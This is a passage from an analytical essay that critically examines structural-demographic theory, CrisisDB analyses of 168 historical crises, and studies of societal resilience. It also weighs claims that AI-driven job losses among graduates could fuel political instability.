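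The pass rates give a different picture of elite competition from the measure in the index. Assuming a population of about 125 million in 1700 and 400 million in both 1850 and 1887, people per degree rose about 2.4-fold between 1691 and 1850, and in 1890 the ratio was still 50 percent above its 1691 level. Candidates per degree rose only 1.8-fold, and by 1890 that ratio was back within 13 percent of its 1691 level. But competition kept increasing at the lower, provincial level, where the pass rate in the Beijing examination fell from 4.6 percent in 1654 to 2.3 percent in 1748 and 1.8 percent in 1874.

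The fiscal term has two problems. First, deficits were partly a result of civil war, since the Qing spent more than 290 million taels of silver suppressing the Taiping. When a rebellion runs from one decade into the next, the deficit it caused in the first can look like a warning of war in the second. Orlandi and colleagues reduce this problem by including the previous decade's wars in the calculation, and the index remains significant. Second, the deficit is negative in years of surplus. If the terms are multiplied, the index would fall in those years as peasants got poorer, unless researchers shift the scale first.

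The paper also gives inconsistent dates for its figures on farmland per person. A table lists 7.87 mu (about half a hectare) in 1600 and 2.78 mu in 1887, but the text gives the same two figures for 1736 and 1851. This may be a slip that did not affect the calculations, but it deserves checking because a claim about which curve rose first depends on dates.

Even if every number is right, the index predicted civil war, not the end of the state. The Qing defeated the Taiping, and stress then eased as the population fell and the court created more posts. The dynasty lasted until the revolution of 1911, about sixty years after the peak. Orlandi and colleagues answer that stress never returned to its earlier low level, and that the dynasty could not also withstand the challenge from foreign powers. This explanation is reasonable, but anyone who used the index in 1850 to predict the dynasty's fall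 would have been wrong for decades.

### States on a simulated map

The theory also underlies a computer model in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* (Bennett 2022). The model divides Africa and Eurasia into regions and simulates states competing for them from 1500 BC to AD 1500. Each state has farmers and a smaller class of warriors. A state expands until mountains, rivals or the cost of supplying distant armies stop it, but its warriors keep multiplying. When they reach 85 percent of the number that any one region can support, a civil war splits the state in two.

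Averaged over the whole period, the simulated states explain 73 percent of the variation in where large states actually existed. The model also suggests why many states last about two centuries. The first states start nearly empty and take around 500 years to fill up with warriors, while the fragments left by a civil war inherit a large warrior class and fill up in about 200.

These results show that the theory is compatible with the broad map of history. They do not test whether surplus elites cause civil wars, because Bennett wrote that rule into the program. A useful comparison would replace the rule with another, such as a fixed yearly chance of civil war, and check whether the simulated map matched history less well. Bennett also chose several settings because they matched the historical record, so some of the agreement comes from tuning.

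The model includes only part of structural-demographic theory. Its farmers cannot become warriors, its governments have no debts, and nobody revolts because of low wages. Its civil wars also aren't collapses in the strict sense, since each one produces two working states that go on fighting their neighbours. Rivals annexed about 70 percent of the simulated states. If real states ended in the same proportions, even a perfect measure of internal pressure would miss most state terminations.

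### Crises without a comparison group

Turchin and Korotayev list about twenty crises that researchers have used the theory to study in detail, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt. They concede that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular, because he had used some of the same data to build the theory. Later studies used new data, and they argue that predicting unknown details of past events is a fair test, one that geologists and evolutionary biologists also use.

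This answers the charge of circularity, but two problems remain. First, the twenty cases are not fully independent. The English Civil War, the fall of the Ming, the Ottoman crisis and Russia's Time of Troubles all belong to the seventeenth century, and the revolutions of 1848 and 1849 spread from one country to the next. Second, and more seriously, researchers picked nearly all the cases because a crisis occurred. An exception is Britain during Chartism, a mass movement for the vote, when pressure was high but reforms averted a revolution.

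Suppose historians examined 1,000 decades, each in the life of some state, and found 100 with a major crisis. Stress was high before 90 of those crises. This would be weak support for the theory until someone also counted the decades in which stress was high and no major crisis followed.

| | Crisis | No crisis | Chance of crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stress | 90 | 310 | 22.5% |
| Low stress | 10 | 590 | 1.7% |

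With these invented numbers, the theory would be an impressive success, because high stress makes a crisis about 13 times as likely. Even so, a forecaster who predicted a crisis every time stress was high would be wrong more than three times out of four. If stress had been high in 900 of the 1,000 decades, the same 90 crises would not support the theory. The existing lists of crises are not enough to tell these situations apart.

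Another common complaint is that researchers choose their measures after they know what happened. Some flexibility is unavoidable because researchers can't use the same measures for Qing China, which had a palace examination, and the United States, which has Pew surveys. One way to reduce the problem is to try several measures and report them all. Orlandi and colleagues did this for popular distress and found that using real wages instead of farmland made no substantial difference. Georgescu's results show that the American index fails the same check for elites.

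The theory has some support from outside Turchin's circle. In October 2019, Chile had its worst upheaval since the return of democracy. In *Squeezed from the top*, Muñoz-Rodríguez, Ferrero and colleagues (2024) trace it to a growing surplus of elites combined with stagnating relative incomes. The Chilean state survived the crisis, and most of the modern evidence likewise concerns unrest rather than collapse.

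### A rival forecast from Oxford

In *Using AI to model future societal instability* (2025), the Oxford researchers Zeng, Blank and Schroeder expect the main strain to come from ageing populations rather than from inequality or surplus elites. Ageing populations need more pensions and health care while fewer people of working age pay taxes. Comparing four countries up to 2050, the researchers forecast a fiscal crisis in China, where the share of people aged 15 to 64 will fall by about 15 percentage points from its 2010 peak. They forecast that India will probably need more tax revenue, and that Sweden will be stable, as will the United States if its politicians can agree on how to pay for the elderly.

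They leave education out of their model, arguing that well-educated people with low incomes have long existed without causing political instability. The Taiping leaders are an obvious counterexample. But they also make a good point against singling out the United States. The share of people with higher education is rising steeply in China, so surplus elites should be an even greater danger there.

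Their forecast of a crisis in China comes from their reasoning about demography, not from their fiscal projection. The projection extends each country's ratio of revenue to spending from its last three years, which produces nearly flat lines and no crisis anywhere. They also gave their data to a 2023 version of the chatbot Claude and considered its answer similar to theirs. But in Claude's figures, Chinese revenue falls from 26 to 23 percent of GDP and spending falls from 35 to 31 percent, so the deficit shrinks slightly.

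Zeng and colleagues use "instability" to mean gradual political tension, whereas Turchin means something closer to state breakdown, so both forecasts could come true. Both also consider a weak treasury important. The next few decades should still help show which account is better. Serious political violence in a solvent United States would favour Turchin, and a Chinese crisis over pensions without a revolt by graduates would favour Zeng and colleagues.

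### Would AI create a surplus of elites?

Timothy Heath argues in Small Wars Journal that AI will put lawyers, programmers and analysts out of work, and that some of them will lead a rebellion. This would be a change from earlier automation, which mostly hurt people without degrees. According to Georgescu, automation explains about 63 percent of the variation in American wage changes between 1980 and 2016, and labour supply about 11 percent. Real earnings fell by 22 percent among men who had not finished high school, while the earnings gap between typical college and high-school graduates almost doubled in thirty years.

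This counts against one link in Turchin's chain, because it means that a surplus of workers was not the main reason for low wages. It fits better with Heath's argument, which starts from technology. But it also means that past automation made a degree more valuable, because computers took over routine work and left graduates the judgement and problem-solving that AI systems are now learning to do.

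There is still little evidence that AI has begun to hurt graduates. Ratigan cites the most relevant evidence, a Stanford finding of lower employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Figures on graduates in jobs that do not require a degree are less useful. Heath puts the American share at over 50 percent even ten years after graduation, which is hard to reconcile with the 42 percent that Lichtenberg reports for recent graduates, who have had less time to find suitable work. Too many degrees or a weak economy could also explain either figure without any effect from AI.

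Turchin's own recent examples are about graduates in general. The 2025 and 2026 entries in *Work on Structural-Demographic Theory* include two essays that credit Zohran Mamdani's election as mayor of New York largely to graduates in insecure, badly paid work. If that is right, it supports the idea that frustrated graduates change politics, but in this case they did so through an election rather than a civil war.

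Heath stresses that displaced professionals would have contacts in the government and the army. The Qing evidence suggests that contacts matter less than he thinks, since the Taiping leaders were failed exam candidates, not dismissed officials. Young graduates who never get a first job may be closer to the historical pattern than senior lawyers who lose theirs. But a rich country with unemployed lawyers differs from Qing China, where the Taiping also recruited from an impoverished peasantry. Chinese labourers were getting shorter, from about 164 cm in the first half of the nineteenth century to under 162 cm by its end.

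Turchin's current index would detect the danger poorly. Suppose 100 members of an elite each have an income of 10. AI halves the income of 80 of them and quadruples that of the 20 who own the AI companies. The average rises to 12, so elite competition in the index falls by 17 percent, even though most of the elite are poorer. To detect this, researchers would have to use the median income or count qualified applicants per professional job.

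Rapid growth would distort the index in other ways. Suppose AI doubles GDP per person while wages rise by 20 percent and government debt stays the same. Workers are better off, but the relative wage has fallen by 40 percent, so popular distress rises by 67 percent. The debt ratio halves, which halves fiscal distress. Without the elite term, stress falls by 17 percent. If AI instead reduced tax revenue by replacing taxpayers, debt would grow and stress could rise. We can't tell from the Qing case whether people revolt when they are gaining in absolute terms but falling behind in relative terms, because Qing peasants were losing in both.

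| Link in the AI argument | Best evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus elites can lead mass rebellions | The Taiping leaders | Good for particular cases |
| High political stress makes internal war more likely | 28 decades of Qing history | Moderate, and mainly for farming societies |
| AI shuts graduates out of professional work | Lower employment of young workers in exposed jobs | Early and limited |
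| Those graduates turn to rebellion | No case involving AI | Conjecture |
| AI weakens the state's finances | Arguments in both directions | Conjecture |

Researchers could start testing the fourth link now. If Heath is right, political violence and support for it should rise faster among graduates in the occupations and cities where entry-level hiring has dropped most than among graduates elsewhere with similar debts and politics. If those graduates mostly retrain, move away or vote for new parties, AI may still transform politics, but the argument that unemployment leads to civil war will have failed.

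## Counting how crises end

Structural-demographic theory explains why societies enter crises but not how those crises end. Someone who predicts that AI will cause a crisis, and concludes that it could bring down civilization, must therefore also assume that crises usually end in collapse. CrisisDB allows a fairly direct test of this assumption because it records what followed each of 168 crises.

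### What followed 168 crises

*All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) is the main analysis of these records. *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (Jehn, 2024) summarizes the detailed results from an earlier version of that analysis. Hoyer's team counted a period as a crisis if unrest or institutional failure seemed to be rising compared with the previous fifty years or so. This definition covers the French Revolution but also the Meiji Restoration, which modernized Japan's government after 1868. The team found 250 cases and dropped 82 for lack of data.

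The median crisis lasted 22 years, though some ended within a year and others went on for more than two centuries. About half involved a civil war. Only around 5 percent, or about eight cases, involved some kind of collapse.

If that is even roughly right, the crisis-outcome claim is false. The 5 percent probably refers to the database's field for population collapse, so it would miss cases like Monte Albán, where a state fell apart while the population grew. But most of the 168 crises could have ended in collapse only if the figure missed more than seventy such cases. Even if all 82 dropped cases were population collapses, the total would be only 90 out of 250, or 36 percent.

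Timothy Heath's argument about jobless professionals holds up better, because he mainly predicts a civil war. If AI did push the United States into a crisis, the chance of civil war would be about even, based on these figures, and the chance of a population collapse perhaps one in twenty. These estimates don't account for how little the country resembles most of the sample.

Hoyer and colleagues also looked for patterns in the consequences of crises. Two consequences go together if they occur in the same crisis more often than chance would produce. For example, if civil war and population collapse are unrelated, about four of the eight population collapses should also have had a civil war. The team reports that the consequences are uncorrelated with one another and largely unpredictable. The predictors in the 2024 preprint by Hoyer, Holder and colleagues included a society's territorial size,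 religion, administrative size and date. They conclude that there is no "typical" crisis.

This can't be true of every pair of outcomes, since a population cannot collapse without declining. It is also weak evidence about rare outcomes. If civil war accompanied three quarters of population collapses, we would expect it in six of the eight. But chance alone would produce six or more about one time in seven, so a standard test would not detect the link. The listed predictors are also broad features of a society, such as its size or religion. Measures of political stress, such as state debt or divisions within the elite, might still predict outcomes that these features do not.

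### "The vast majority" and 5 percent

Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026), members of the same team, sound much gloomier in their policy brief *Flattening the curve on societal crisis*. They write that the "vast majority" of these crises led to massive loss of life, the failure of critical institutions, civil war or complete collapse. A reader could easily take this to mean that most societies in crisis collapse.

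The two statements are compatible because the brief counts any crisis with at least one consequence on its list. If there were fifteen possible consequences, each with an independent 20 percent chance of occurring, over 96 percent of crises would have at least one, although any particular consequence would be absent from 80 percent of crises.

The first sixteen records in Seshat's public table show the same thing with real cases. Half of them come from the Americas before Columbus, where archaeologists have studied many abandoned cities, so they are not a random sample. The table counts inferred codes together with direct ones.

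| Consequence | Present | Absent | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population decline | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Uprising | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Fragmentation of the state | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Population collapse | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Epidemic | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Loss of the capital | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Civil war | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Killing of a ruler | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Conquest | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| Any of six kinds of reform | 4 | 4 | 8 |

All sixteen crises had at least one harmful consequence. Twelve had at least one of population decline, state fragmentation, civil war or conquest, although none of these four occurred in more than eight crises. The count of twelve could rise to thirteen, because the coders marked population decline as absent for the East Roman Empire in the 540s, yet they describe a plague that killed 300,000 people in Constantinople in a single year.

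Five of the sixteen records on the first page of the table show a population collapse, far more than 5 percent. If the whole database has only about eight collapses, the other 150 or so records contain about three, and someone who read only the first page would greatly overestimate how often crises end this way.

The brief goes beyond the evidence in one place. It states that when inequality and the competition it causes go unchecked, violent unrest, devastating civil war and widespread misery follow in almost every instance. But only about half of crises included civil war. That is hard to reconcile with the claim unless nearly all the other societies acted in time, which the brief describes as rare.

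The brief measures the severity of a crisis by counting how many of fifteen outcomes occurred. This count can mislead, as the comparison of Tiwanaku with Western Han China showed. In the public codes, the American Civil War scores 5, and the abandonment of Cahokia, the largest town north of Mexico before European contact, scores 2.

### Time, age and reform

Crises have not become milder. According to Jehn, severe ones were as likely in 1850 as in 1000 BC, and those of the last thousand years were, if anything, slightly worse. He considers this finding fairly robust, because only bad crises from the distant past left a record. That bias would make early crises look worse, so it would exaggerate any improvement.

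Gaps in the data could make crises seem to have worsened over the last thousand years. In the sixteen records above, the eight crises from the Americas before Columbus have an average of seven unknowns each among the fifteen harmful outcomes. The other eight crises have three unknowns in total. If the team added up only the outcomes that coders could confirm, poorly documented crises would score too low, and early crises tend to be poorly documented.

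Crises in the second half of a polity's life were slightly more severe than those in the first half. Jehn reads this as weak support for Joseph Tainter's view that complexity brings diminishing returns. But the halves depend on when the polity ended, and if severe crises are more likely to end a polity, they will cluster late in its life even if age has no effect on severity. The pattern is poor evidence that crises worsen as polities age. Some polities in the same data lasted long after a major crisis, while others ended in a minor one. Jehn counts this against the idea that each cycle in a state's history ends with a great upheaval.

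Reform is the hopeful outcome, but the preprint found none after most crises, and bigger crises did not lead to more of it. Reforms followed 65 percent of crises with a revolution and 23 percent of those without. Jehn suggests that people who want reform should start a revolution and find a way to keep it under control. The figures don't show that revolutions cause reform, because the team defines a revolution as an attempt to create new political institutions. Societies in which many people demand reform will have more revolutions and more reforms, whether or not revolutions cause reforms.

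The reform figures also depend on how unknowns are counted. In eight of the sixteen records, the coders marked all six reform fields as unknown. Four of the sixteen crises led to reform if those eight are counted as having none, or four of eight if they are left out. Counting unknowns as absences was the mistake behind the retraction of the moralizing-gods paper, and here it would make past societies look less adaptable than they were.

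### A database without calm societies

CrisisDB contains only crises, so it cannot show how often a society under stress has one. The compilers tried to include near misses, such as the Medang kingdom of eighth-century Java, where ruling families of different religions competed without going to war. Many historians would not call that a crisis. But a society needed some sign of trouble to be included, so a country with falling wages, frustrated graduates and no unrest would not appear.

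A forecast needs both rates:

Chance of collapse = chance that stress leads to a crisis × chance that a crisis ends in collapse

If 5 percent of crises end in collapse, then 1 percent of stressed societies collapse when one in five has a crisis, and 4 percent collapse when four in five do. CrisisDB provides an estimate only for the second step, from crisis to collapse. That estimate is probably somewhat high, because historians suggested the cases and are more likely to remember a disaster than a bad decade that passed. If they overlooked one mild crisis for every crisis they listed, the 5 percent would fall to 2.5 percent.

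The lack of calm societies for comparison also weakens claims about causes. An article published by Philea (2023), an association of European foundations, reports that analysis of CrisisDB points to falling living standards and elite overproduction as the causes of crises, with inequality only a sign of them, but data on crises alone cannot establish this.

### Four crises that turned out well

*Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) examines how four societies that faced rising unrest avoided the worst outcomes.

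| Case | Reforms | Outside conditions | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 494–287 BC | Tribunes to protect commoners; an end to debt bondage; land grants; binding votes by the commoners' assembly | Conquests in Italy; colonies for poor citizens; constant threat of war | Political violence and civil wars from 133 BC |
| England, 1819–1838 | A wider vote; labour laws; later welfare measures | A large empire; mass emigration | No civil war or revolution |
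| Russia, 1855–1881 | The end of serfdom; changes to courts, schools and military service | Territorial expansion until the Crimean War | The tsar's assassination in 1881; revolution in 1917 |
| United States, 1914–1939 | Income tax; union rights; pensions and public works | Earlier expansion; the First World War | Low unrest for several decades |

In Rome, commoners withdrew from the city in 494 BC and refused to fight until the aristocrats gave them officials of their own. Rome was at war in almost every decade of the period, so the aristocrats needed soldiers and had a strong reason to compromise. In the United States, John D. Rockefeller Jr. began to promote talks with representatives elected by workers after the bloody Colorado coalfield war of 1913 and 1914, which involved mines he partly owned.

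Complexity Science Hub's *When Collapse Wasn’t Inevitable* lists three things that helped four countries avoid collapse: elites willing to give up some wealth and privilege, reforms broad enough to address several grievances at once, and a state able to sustain them. The policy brief recommends much the same things to modern governments but leaves out most of the outside help the four countries had. All four had recently gained territory, which gave them resources to spend on reform, and Rome and England could also "export" people who might have joined a revolt at home.

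Hoyer and colleagues reasonably argue that emigration was not decisive in England, since Ireland lost a larger share of its people and had more political violence. But the same Parliament governed Ireland, which had its own Reform Act in 1832. By the same reasoning, Parliament's reforms were not enough either.

The English case has other problems. *Crises Averted* ends the crisis in 1838 with the "passing" of the People's Charter, a list of demands that included votes for all men. It states that the reforms were largely carried out, culminating in votes for all male citizens in 1867. But the Charter was only published in 1838, and Britain did not give all men the vote until 1918. Seshat's record of the same crisis runs to 1848. In that record, Parliament refused to hear the Chartists' petition, soldiers killed protesters at Newport, courts jailed or transported the leaders, and the movement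 declined without getting what it asked for. *Crises Averted* also presents the Poor Law of 1834 as an attempt to support the poor, while Seshat records that the law took away aid outside the workhouse and so helped to provoke the movement. Some reforms did pass, but repression is at least as plausible an explanation for the quiet that followed.

A simpler explanation for the good outcomes is that the pressure was lower. Hoyer and colleagues find little sign of a weak treasury in Rome and call it a minor factor in England. The political stress index multiplies its three pressures together, so a healthy treasury keeps the whole index down. Hoyer and colleagues acknowledge that this might explain the mild outcomes, and that they have not calculated the index for their four cases. Yet they also write that all four "unequivocally" faced growing pressure from all three sources, which their own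 chapters on Rome and England contradict.

Four deliberately chosen successes could not establish what helps societies avoid disaster, even if every detail were right. If elites backed broad reforms in all four, that would be evidence for reform only if elites backed such reforms less often in the crises that ended in disaster. The article does mention failed half-measures, such as Qing China letting more candidates pass its examinations without creating more posts for them. But it is easy to call a reform a half-measure after it has failed. In the team's larger dataset, states with more complex administrations reformed less, which is some reason to doubt that state capacity helps.

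Deciding what counts as success is difficult too. About 150 years passed between the end of Rome's crisis and the violence of 133 BC, and Hoyer and colleagues count this as a crisis averted, at least for a time. They concede that Russia's reforms, which held off crisis for only a few decades, arguably just delayed it. The policy brief's example of failure is fourteenth-century Egypt, where the Mamluk rulers responded to plague and floods by building monuments to themselves. Civil war followed, and according to the brief, the empire collapsed "not long after". But it lasted until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517, about 170 years after the plague arrived.

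### Rival explanations

Other scholars have proposed many more reasons why some crises end better than others. *State Crisis Theory* (Hartley 2024) combines research on institutions, ecology, structural-demographic theory, world trade systems and revolutions, and sorts societies' responses to crises into four kinds.

| Response | What happens | Conditions that theorists think favour it |
|---|---|---|
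| Reform | Fairly peaceful social or political change | Open institutions; economic equality; foreign support for reformers |
| Entrenchment | Elites strengthen the state and resist change | Closed institutions; united elites; foreign support for rulers |
| Breakdown | Long and violent conflict | Partly open institutions; divided elites; exclusion of ethnic or religious groups |
| Collapse | Depopulation and loss of state functions, sometimes of culture | Invasion; environmental exhaustion; rigid institutions; reluctance to abandon costly investments |

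The entry for partly open institutions is the least obvious. An open state can reform in time and a closed one can suppress dissent, but a partly open one may be unable to do either.

Hartley's main contribution is to separate crises of scarcity from crises of sufficiency, which happen while wealth and population are growing. New technology, fast-growing cities and newly rich groups can all bring on a crisis of sufficiency by threatening the old elite. Scholars generally expect such crises to end in reform, entrenchment or breakdown, and expect collapse only under scarcity. A political crisis caused by AI-driven growth would at least begin as a crisis of sufficiency. That is only mildly reassuring, because the link between collapse and scarcity is partly true by definition, since a society with a growing population and economy is not collapsing. A civil war that destroyed farms and power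 stations could also turn a crisis of sufficiency into one of scarcity.

Hartley finds no outright contradictions between the theories once this distinction is made, and calls them "competing but compatible". Their compatibility makes them hard to test. He lists 17 factors that might shape the response to a crisis of scarcity, enough that a historian can find an explanation for almost any outcome. About eight population collapses are far too few to tell which of the 17 matter.

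Elite unity would be a good variable to test first, because theories differ on its effects. In *Crises Averted*, cooperation among elites makes reform possible. In most of the work that Hartley reviews, it makes entrenchment more likely, and the policy brief acknowledges that a united elite can block change. Researchers could give coders only the evidence from before each crisis turned violent, have them rate how united the elite was and whether it supported reform, and compare the ratings with the outcomes. If united elites entrench as often as they reform, unity may help a state survive without making it fairer. If elite support for reform was as common before the disasters as before the averted crises, the main lesson of *Crises Averted* would be wrong.

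## Testing whether repeated shocks wear societies down

Even if most crises end without collapse, each could leave a society a little weaker for the next. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, that small harms from AI build up until they pass a critical threshold, depends on this erosion claim being true of AI. There are two main theories of how erosion works. Tainter argues that societies exhaust themselves by responding to problems. The other theory, from the study of ecosystems and climate, is that a system under growing strain takes longer and longer to recover.

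### Diminishing returns to complexity

Tainter's explanation of collapse runs as follows:

1. A society meets a problem, such as an invasion or a run of bad harvests, and solves it by adding complexity, for example more officials, soldiers or rules.
2. The additions cost food, labour and money, and they go on costing after the problem has passed.
3. People try the cheapest and most effective solutions first, so each later addition brings a smaller benefit.
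4. Eventually an addition costs more than it brings in, and the society starts using up its reserves.
5. A shock that it could once have absorbed then brings it down.

Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2024) turned this into a computer model in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*. The model starts with 400 randomly linked family lines, all labourers. A labourer linked to at least one administrator produces more, but administrators produce nothing. At each step, a random shock destroys part of the available energy. If what remains is less than the society needs, one more labourer permanently becomes an administrator.

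A simplified version of the model shows the diminishing returns. Suppose any two families have a 2 percent chance of being linked, an ordinary labourer produces 1 unit, and a labourer with an administrator produces 1.5 units.

| Administrators | Total output | Change per extra administrator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | – |
| 20 | 443 | +2.2 |
| 50 | 461 | +0.6 |
| 100 | 430 | −0.6 |
| 200 | 298 | −1.3 |

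The first administrators coordinate many labourers who had no coordinator. Later ones mostly duplicate existing links, and each takes a labourer out of production. With 50 administrators, a society that needs 400 units of output falls short only after a shock of more than 13 percent. Such shocks do occur, and every shortage adds another administrator. Once there are more than 126 administrators, output is below 400 even in a good year, so the society appoints another at every step until nobody is left to work.

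The model society collapses because it can never dismiss anyone and does not respond when its remedy stops working. Schunck and colleagues admit that this "hardwires" collapse into the model. They defend the rule by citing Tainter's view that societies rarely simplify on purpose, although Tainter himself describes the Byzantine Empire as having done so. The model therefore shows that the theory is coherent but provides no evidence that it is true.

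They also tried letting families switch roles at random, and collapse became unlikely once more than about one family per step switched. But the model defines collapse as producing nothing at all. In their example with a switching rate of 2 percent per step, slightly over half the families ended up as administrators, and the society counted as surviving even though it produced only about half the energy it needed.

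Real data on the theory are scarce. Schunck and colleagues mention that American regulations grew by about 2,500 pages a year between 1950 and 2000, but a page count measures only complexity, not its benefits. A proper test needs data on both, such as the number of tax collectors in an empire over several centuries and the revenue each brought in.

### Slower recovery near a tipping point

At a tipping point, a small push causes a large change that is hard to reverse. Many systems recover from disturbances more slowly as they approach one, a pattern researchers call critical slowing down. The usual analogy is a ball in a valley. As the valley gets shallower, the ball takes longer to roll back after a nudge, and a smaller nudge can send it over the edge.

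Researchers can look for two indirect signs of declining resilience in a long series of measurements. One is rising autocorrelation, which means that each year's departure from normal increasingly resembles the previous year's because the system has not had time to recover. The other is rising variance, which means that the swings grow larger because new shocks arrive before the effects of old ones have faded.

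Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, illustrate this with a model of public attitudes:

A(t) = tanh(P + c·A(t−1) + σξ(t))

A is the average attitude to change, from −1 (everyone is content) to +1 (everyone wants change). P is how serious people think their problems are, c is the pressure to agree with others, and σξ(t) is a random shock such as a bad harvest. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. Setting c at 1.5 gives these values:

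| Seriousness of problems (P) | Average attitude | Share of a small disturbance left after five years | Size of typical swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.86 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.15 | −0.75 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.20 | −0.65 | 50% | 4 |

Just above 0.20 the contented state disappears, and the average attitude jumps to about +0.92. Before the jump, most people still seem content, and the average has moved only a little. Swings are a clearer warning, because by then they have become four times as large and last much longer.

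### Pueblo societies

Scheffer and colleagues looked for these signs among the Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest between about AD 500 and 1300. Construction there came in waves, each ending with a sharp drop, after which people changed where they lived, how they built and how they made pottery. Tree rings date many of the surviving timbers to the exact year of cutting, so the team could count the trees felled each year and compare the counts with yearly growing conditions for maize.

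The researchers removed the long-term trend from each wave and measured autocorrelation in a moving window, usually 60 years long. Autocorrelation and variance both rose before four of the five drops in construction. The researchers compared these rises with those in 1,000 randomized versions of each series and estimated a probability of 0.0038 that chance would produce such a consistent pattern. Drought alone does not explain the drops, since many periods that were bad for growing maize passed without a drop in construction.

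The method gave a warning before the other four changes, which people lived through, but not before the most dramatic one. In the late 1200s, the whole remaining farming population left the Four Corners region during a severe climatic downturn, and the preceding decades show no clear loss of resilience.

Part of the rise in autocorrelation could come from having fewer surviving timbers from the early decades. Suppose that building always varied by about 30 percent around its trend, and that 60 percent of any departure always carried over to the next year. With five surviving timbers a year, chance variation in how many survived would hide most of this pattern, and the measured autocorrelation would be about 0.19. With fifty a year, it would be about 0.49. The team scanned periods in which construction was growing, so autocorrelation could rise and recovery could seem to slow even if the society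 recovered as quickly as before. Randomly discarding timbers from the busy decades until the counts matched the early ones would remove this effect, but changing the smoothing or the length of the window, as the team did, would not.

The study also lacks a comparison group. It located each drop by eye and examined the preceding years, but did not report how often the same signs appeared without a drop following. False alarms and missed warnings are a known problem in other fields, as the title of *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* suggests, and lakes are much easier to measure than societies.

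Even if the slowing was real, it is not direct evidence that repeated shocks wore Pueblo societies down. Scheffer and colleagues think these societies became fragile mainly for internal reasons, such as crowded villages, distant fields, inequality and violence. Scheffer's 2023 study of ageing states found that risk rose as states aged, but did not show that past shocks caused the rise. Researchers could test for erosion by using the same tree rings to check whether construction took longer to recover from the third drought of a period than from a first drought of similar size.

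### More downturns, better recovery

The largest comparison of this kind suggests that repeated shocks made past populations more resilient. For *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) gathered radiocarbon dates spanning 30,000 years from 16 regions between the Arctic and the tropics. Radiocarbon dating gives the approximate age of charcoal, bone and other once-living material. Larger populations leave more of this material behind, so archaeologists use the number of dates from a period as a rough index of population.

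The team fitted a growth curve to each region and found 154 downturns, in which the index fell clearly below the curve. The median downturn lasted 98 years. They scored each one for resistance (how little the population fell) and resilience (how far it had recovered by the end):

Resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (b + |b − x|)

Resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

Here b is the index at the start, x is its lowest point and e is its value at the end. A population that falls from 100 to 60 and climbs back to 90 scores 0.43 for resistance and 0.6 for resilience. The maximum for each score is 1.

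Populations with more frequent downturns scored better on both resistance and resilience. The frequency of downturns accounted for 46 percent of the variation in resistance and 29 percent in resilience, and it predicted both better than climate, land use or any other factor the researchers tried. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups. Riris and colleagues speculate that downturns taught people about their land and strengthened the networks through which they shared knowledge.

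If this is right, the erosion claim is false as a general rule. But the team measured frequency oddly, dividing each downturn's place in its region's sequence by that downturn's length. A region's third downturn has a frequency of 60 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 10 if it lasted 300. Short downturns therefore count as more frequent, and they also have less time to become deep. The way frequency was calculated may account for some of its link with resistance.

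The resilience formula has a flaw too. If the population in the example ended at 140, well above where it started, it would score 0, the same as if it had stayed at 60. This matters less, because 133 of the 154 downturns ended below their starting level. It would still be worth using the public data to run a simpler test of whether each region's second, third and fourth downturns did less damage than its first, after allowing for their length and the number of dates.

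Survivorship bias also affects this evidence. A population that died out after its second shock could not have a third, so regions with many recorded downturns are those where the population kept recovering. The people were not always the same, however. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin*, a recent study of a Neolithic decline in France, reports a break between the populations before and after the decline. In a radiocarbon index, newcomers settling empty land look like a recovery.

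The Pueblo and radiocarbon results can nonetheless both be right, because how well a society recovers depends on the time between shocks. Suppose each shock does 10 units of damage. If a fifth of the accumulated damage remains when the next shock arrives, the total never exceeds 12.5 units. If four fifths remains, the total climbs toward 50. A society that breaks at 30 units would survive indefinitely in the first case but eventually break in the second. With time to recover, people can also learn from each shock, which would explain why experience sometimes helps.

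Forests provide a parallel. *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance* found that forests regrew faster where disturbances had been more frequent over the long run. Other studies found that disturbance slowed recovery, but they mostly concerned damage by humans over short periods, and the paper attributes the difference to the kind of disturbance. Repeated shocks may likewise wear societies down only when they come faster than societies can repair the damage.

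### The same climate, different outcomes

One drought or cold spell often hits several societies at once, so climate history lets us compare how different societies fared under the same shock. *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) draws on more than 150 crises in CrisisDB and finds that similar shocks had very different results. England and France both went through the cold of the seventeenth century, and both had major upheavals in the 1640s and 1650s. But France also had a series of revolutions between 1789 and 1870, when the climate was better, while England had none in that period.

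In the eighteenth century, Qing China's public granaries got the country through droughts and floods without serious turmoil. Comparable shocks in the nineteenth century came with a sharp rise in violence. Hoyer and colleagues attribute the change to population growth, frustrated elites and corruption in the granary system. None of these was obviously a result of the earlier droughts, so the case is not clear evidence that repeated shocks wore the state down.

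The Ottoman Empire survived worse shocks in the 1590s, when it suffered the longest drought in the eastern Mediterranean for six centuries, along with rebellion, famine and disease. Some areas lost half their people or more. Hoyer and colleagues credit waterworks, relief systems and strong social cohesion. However, their evidence for cohesion is partly that the state suppressed the rebellions. They are therefore inferring cohesion partly from the survival it is meant to explain, and an argument of that form would fit any outcome.

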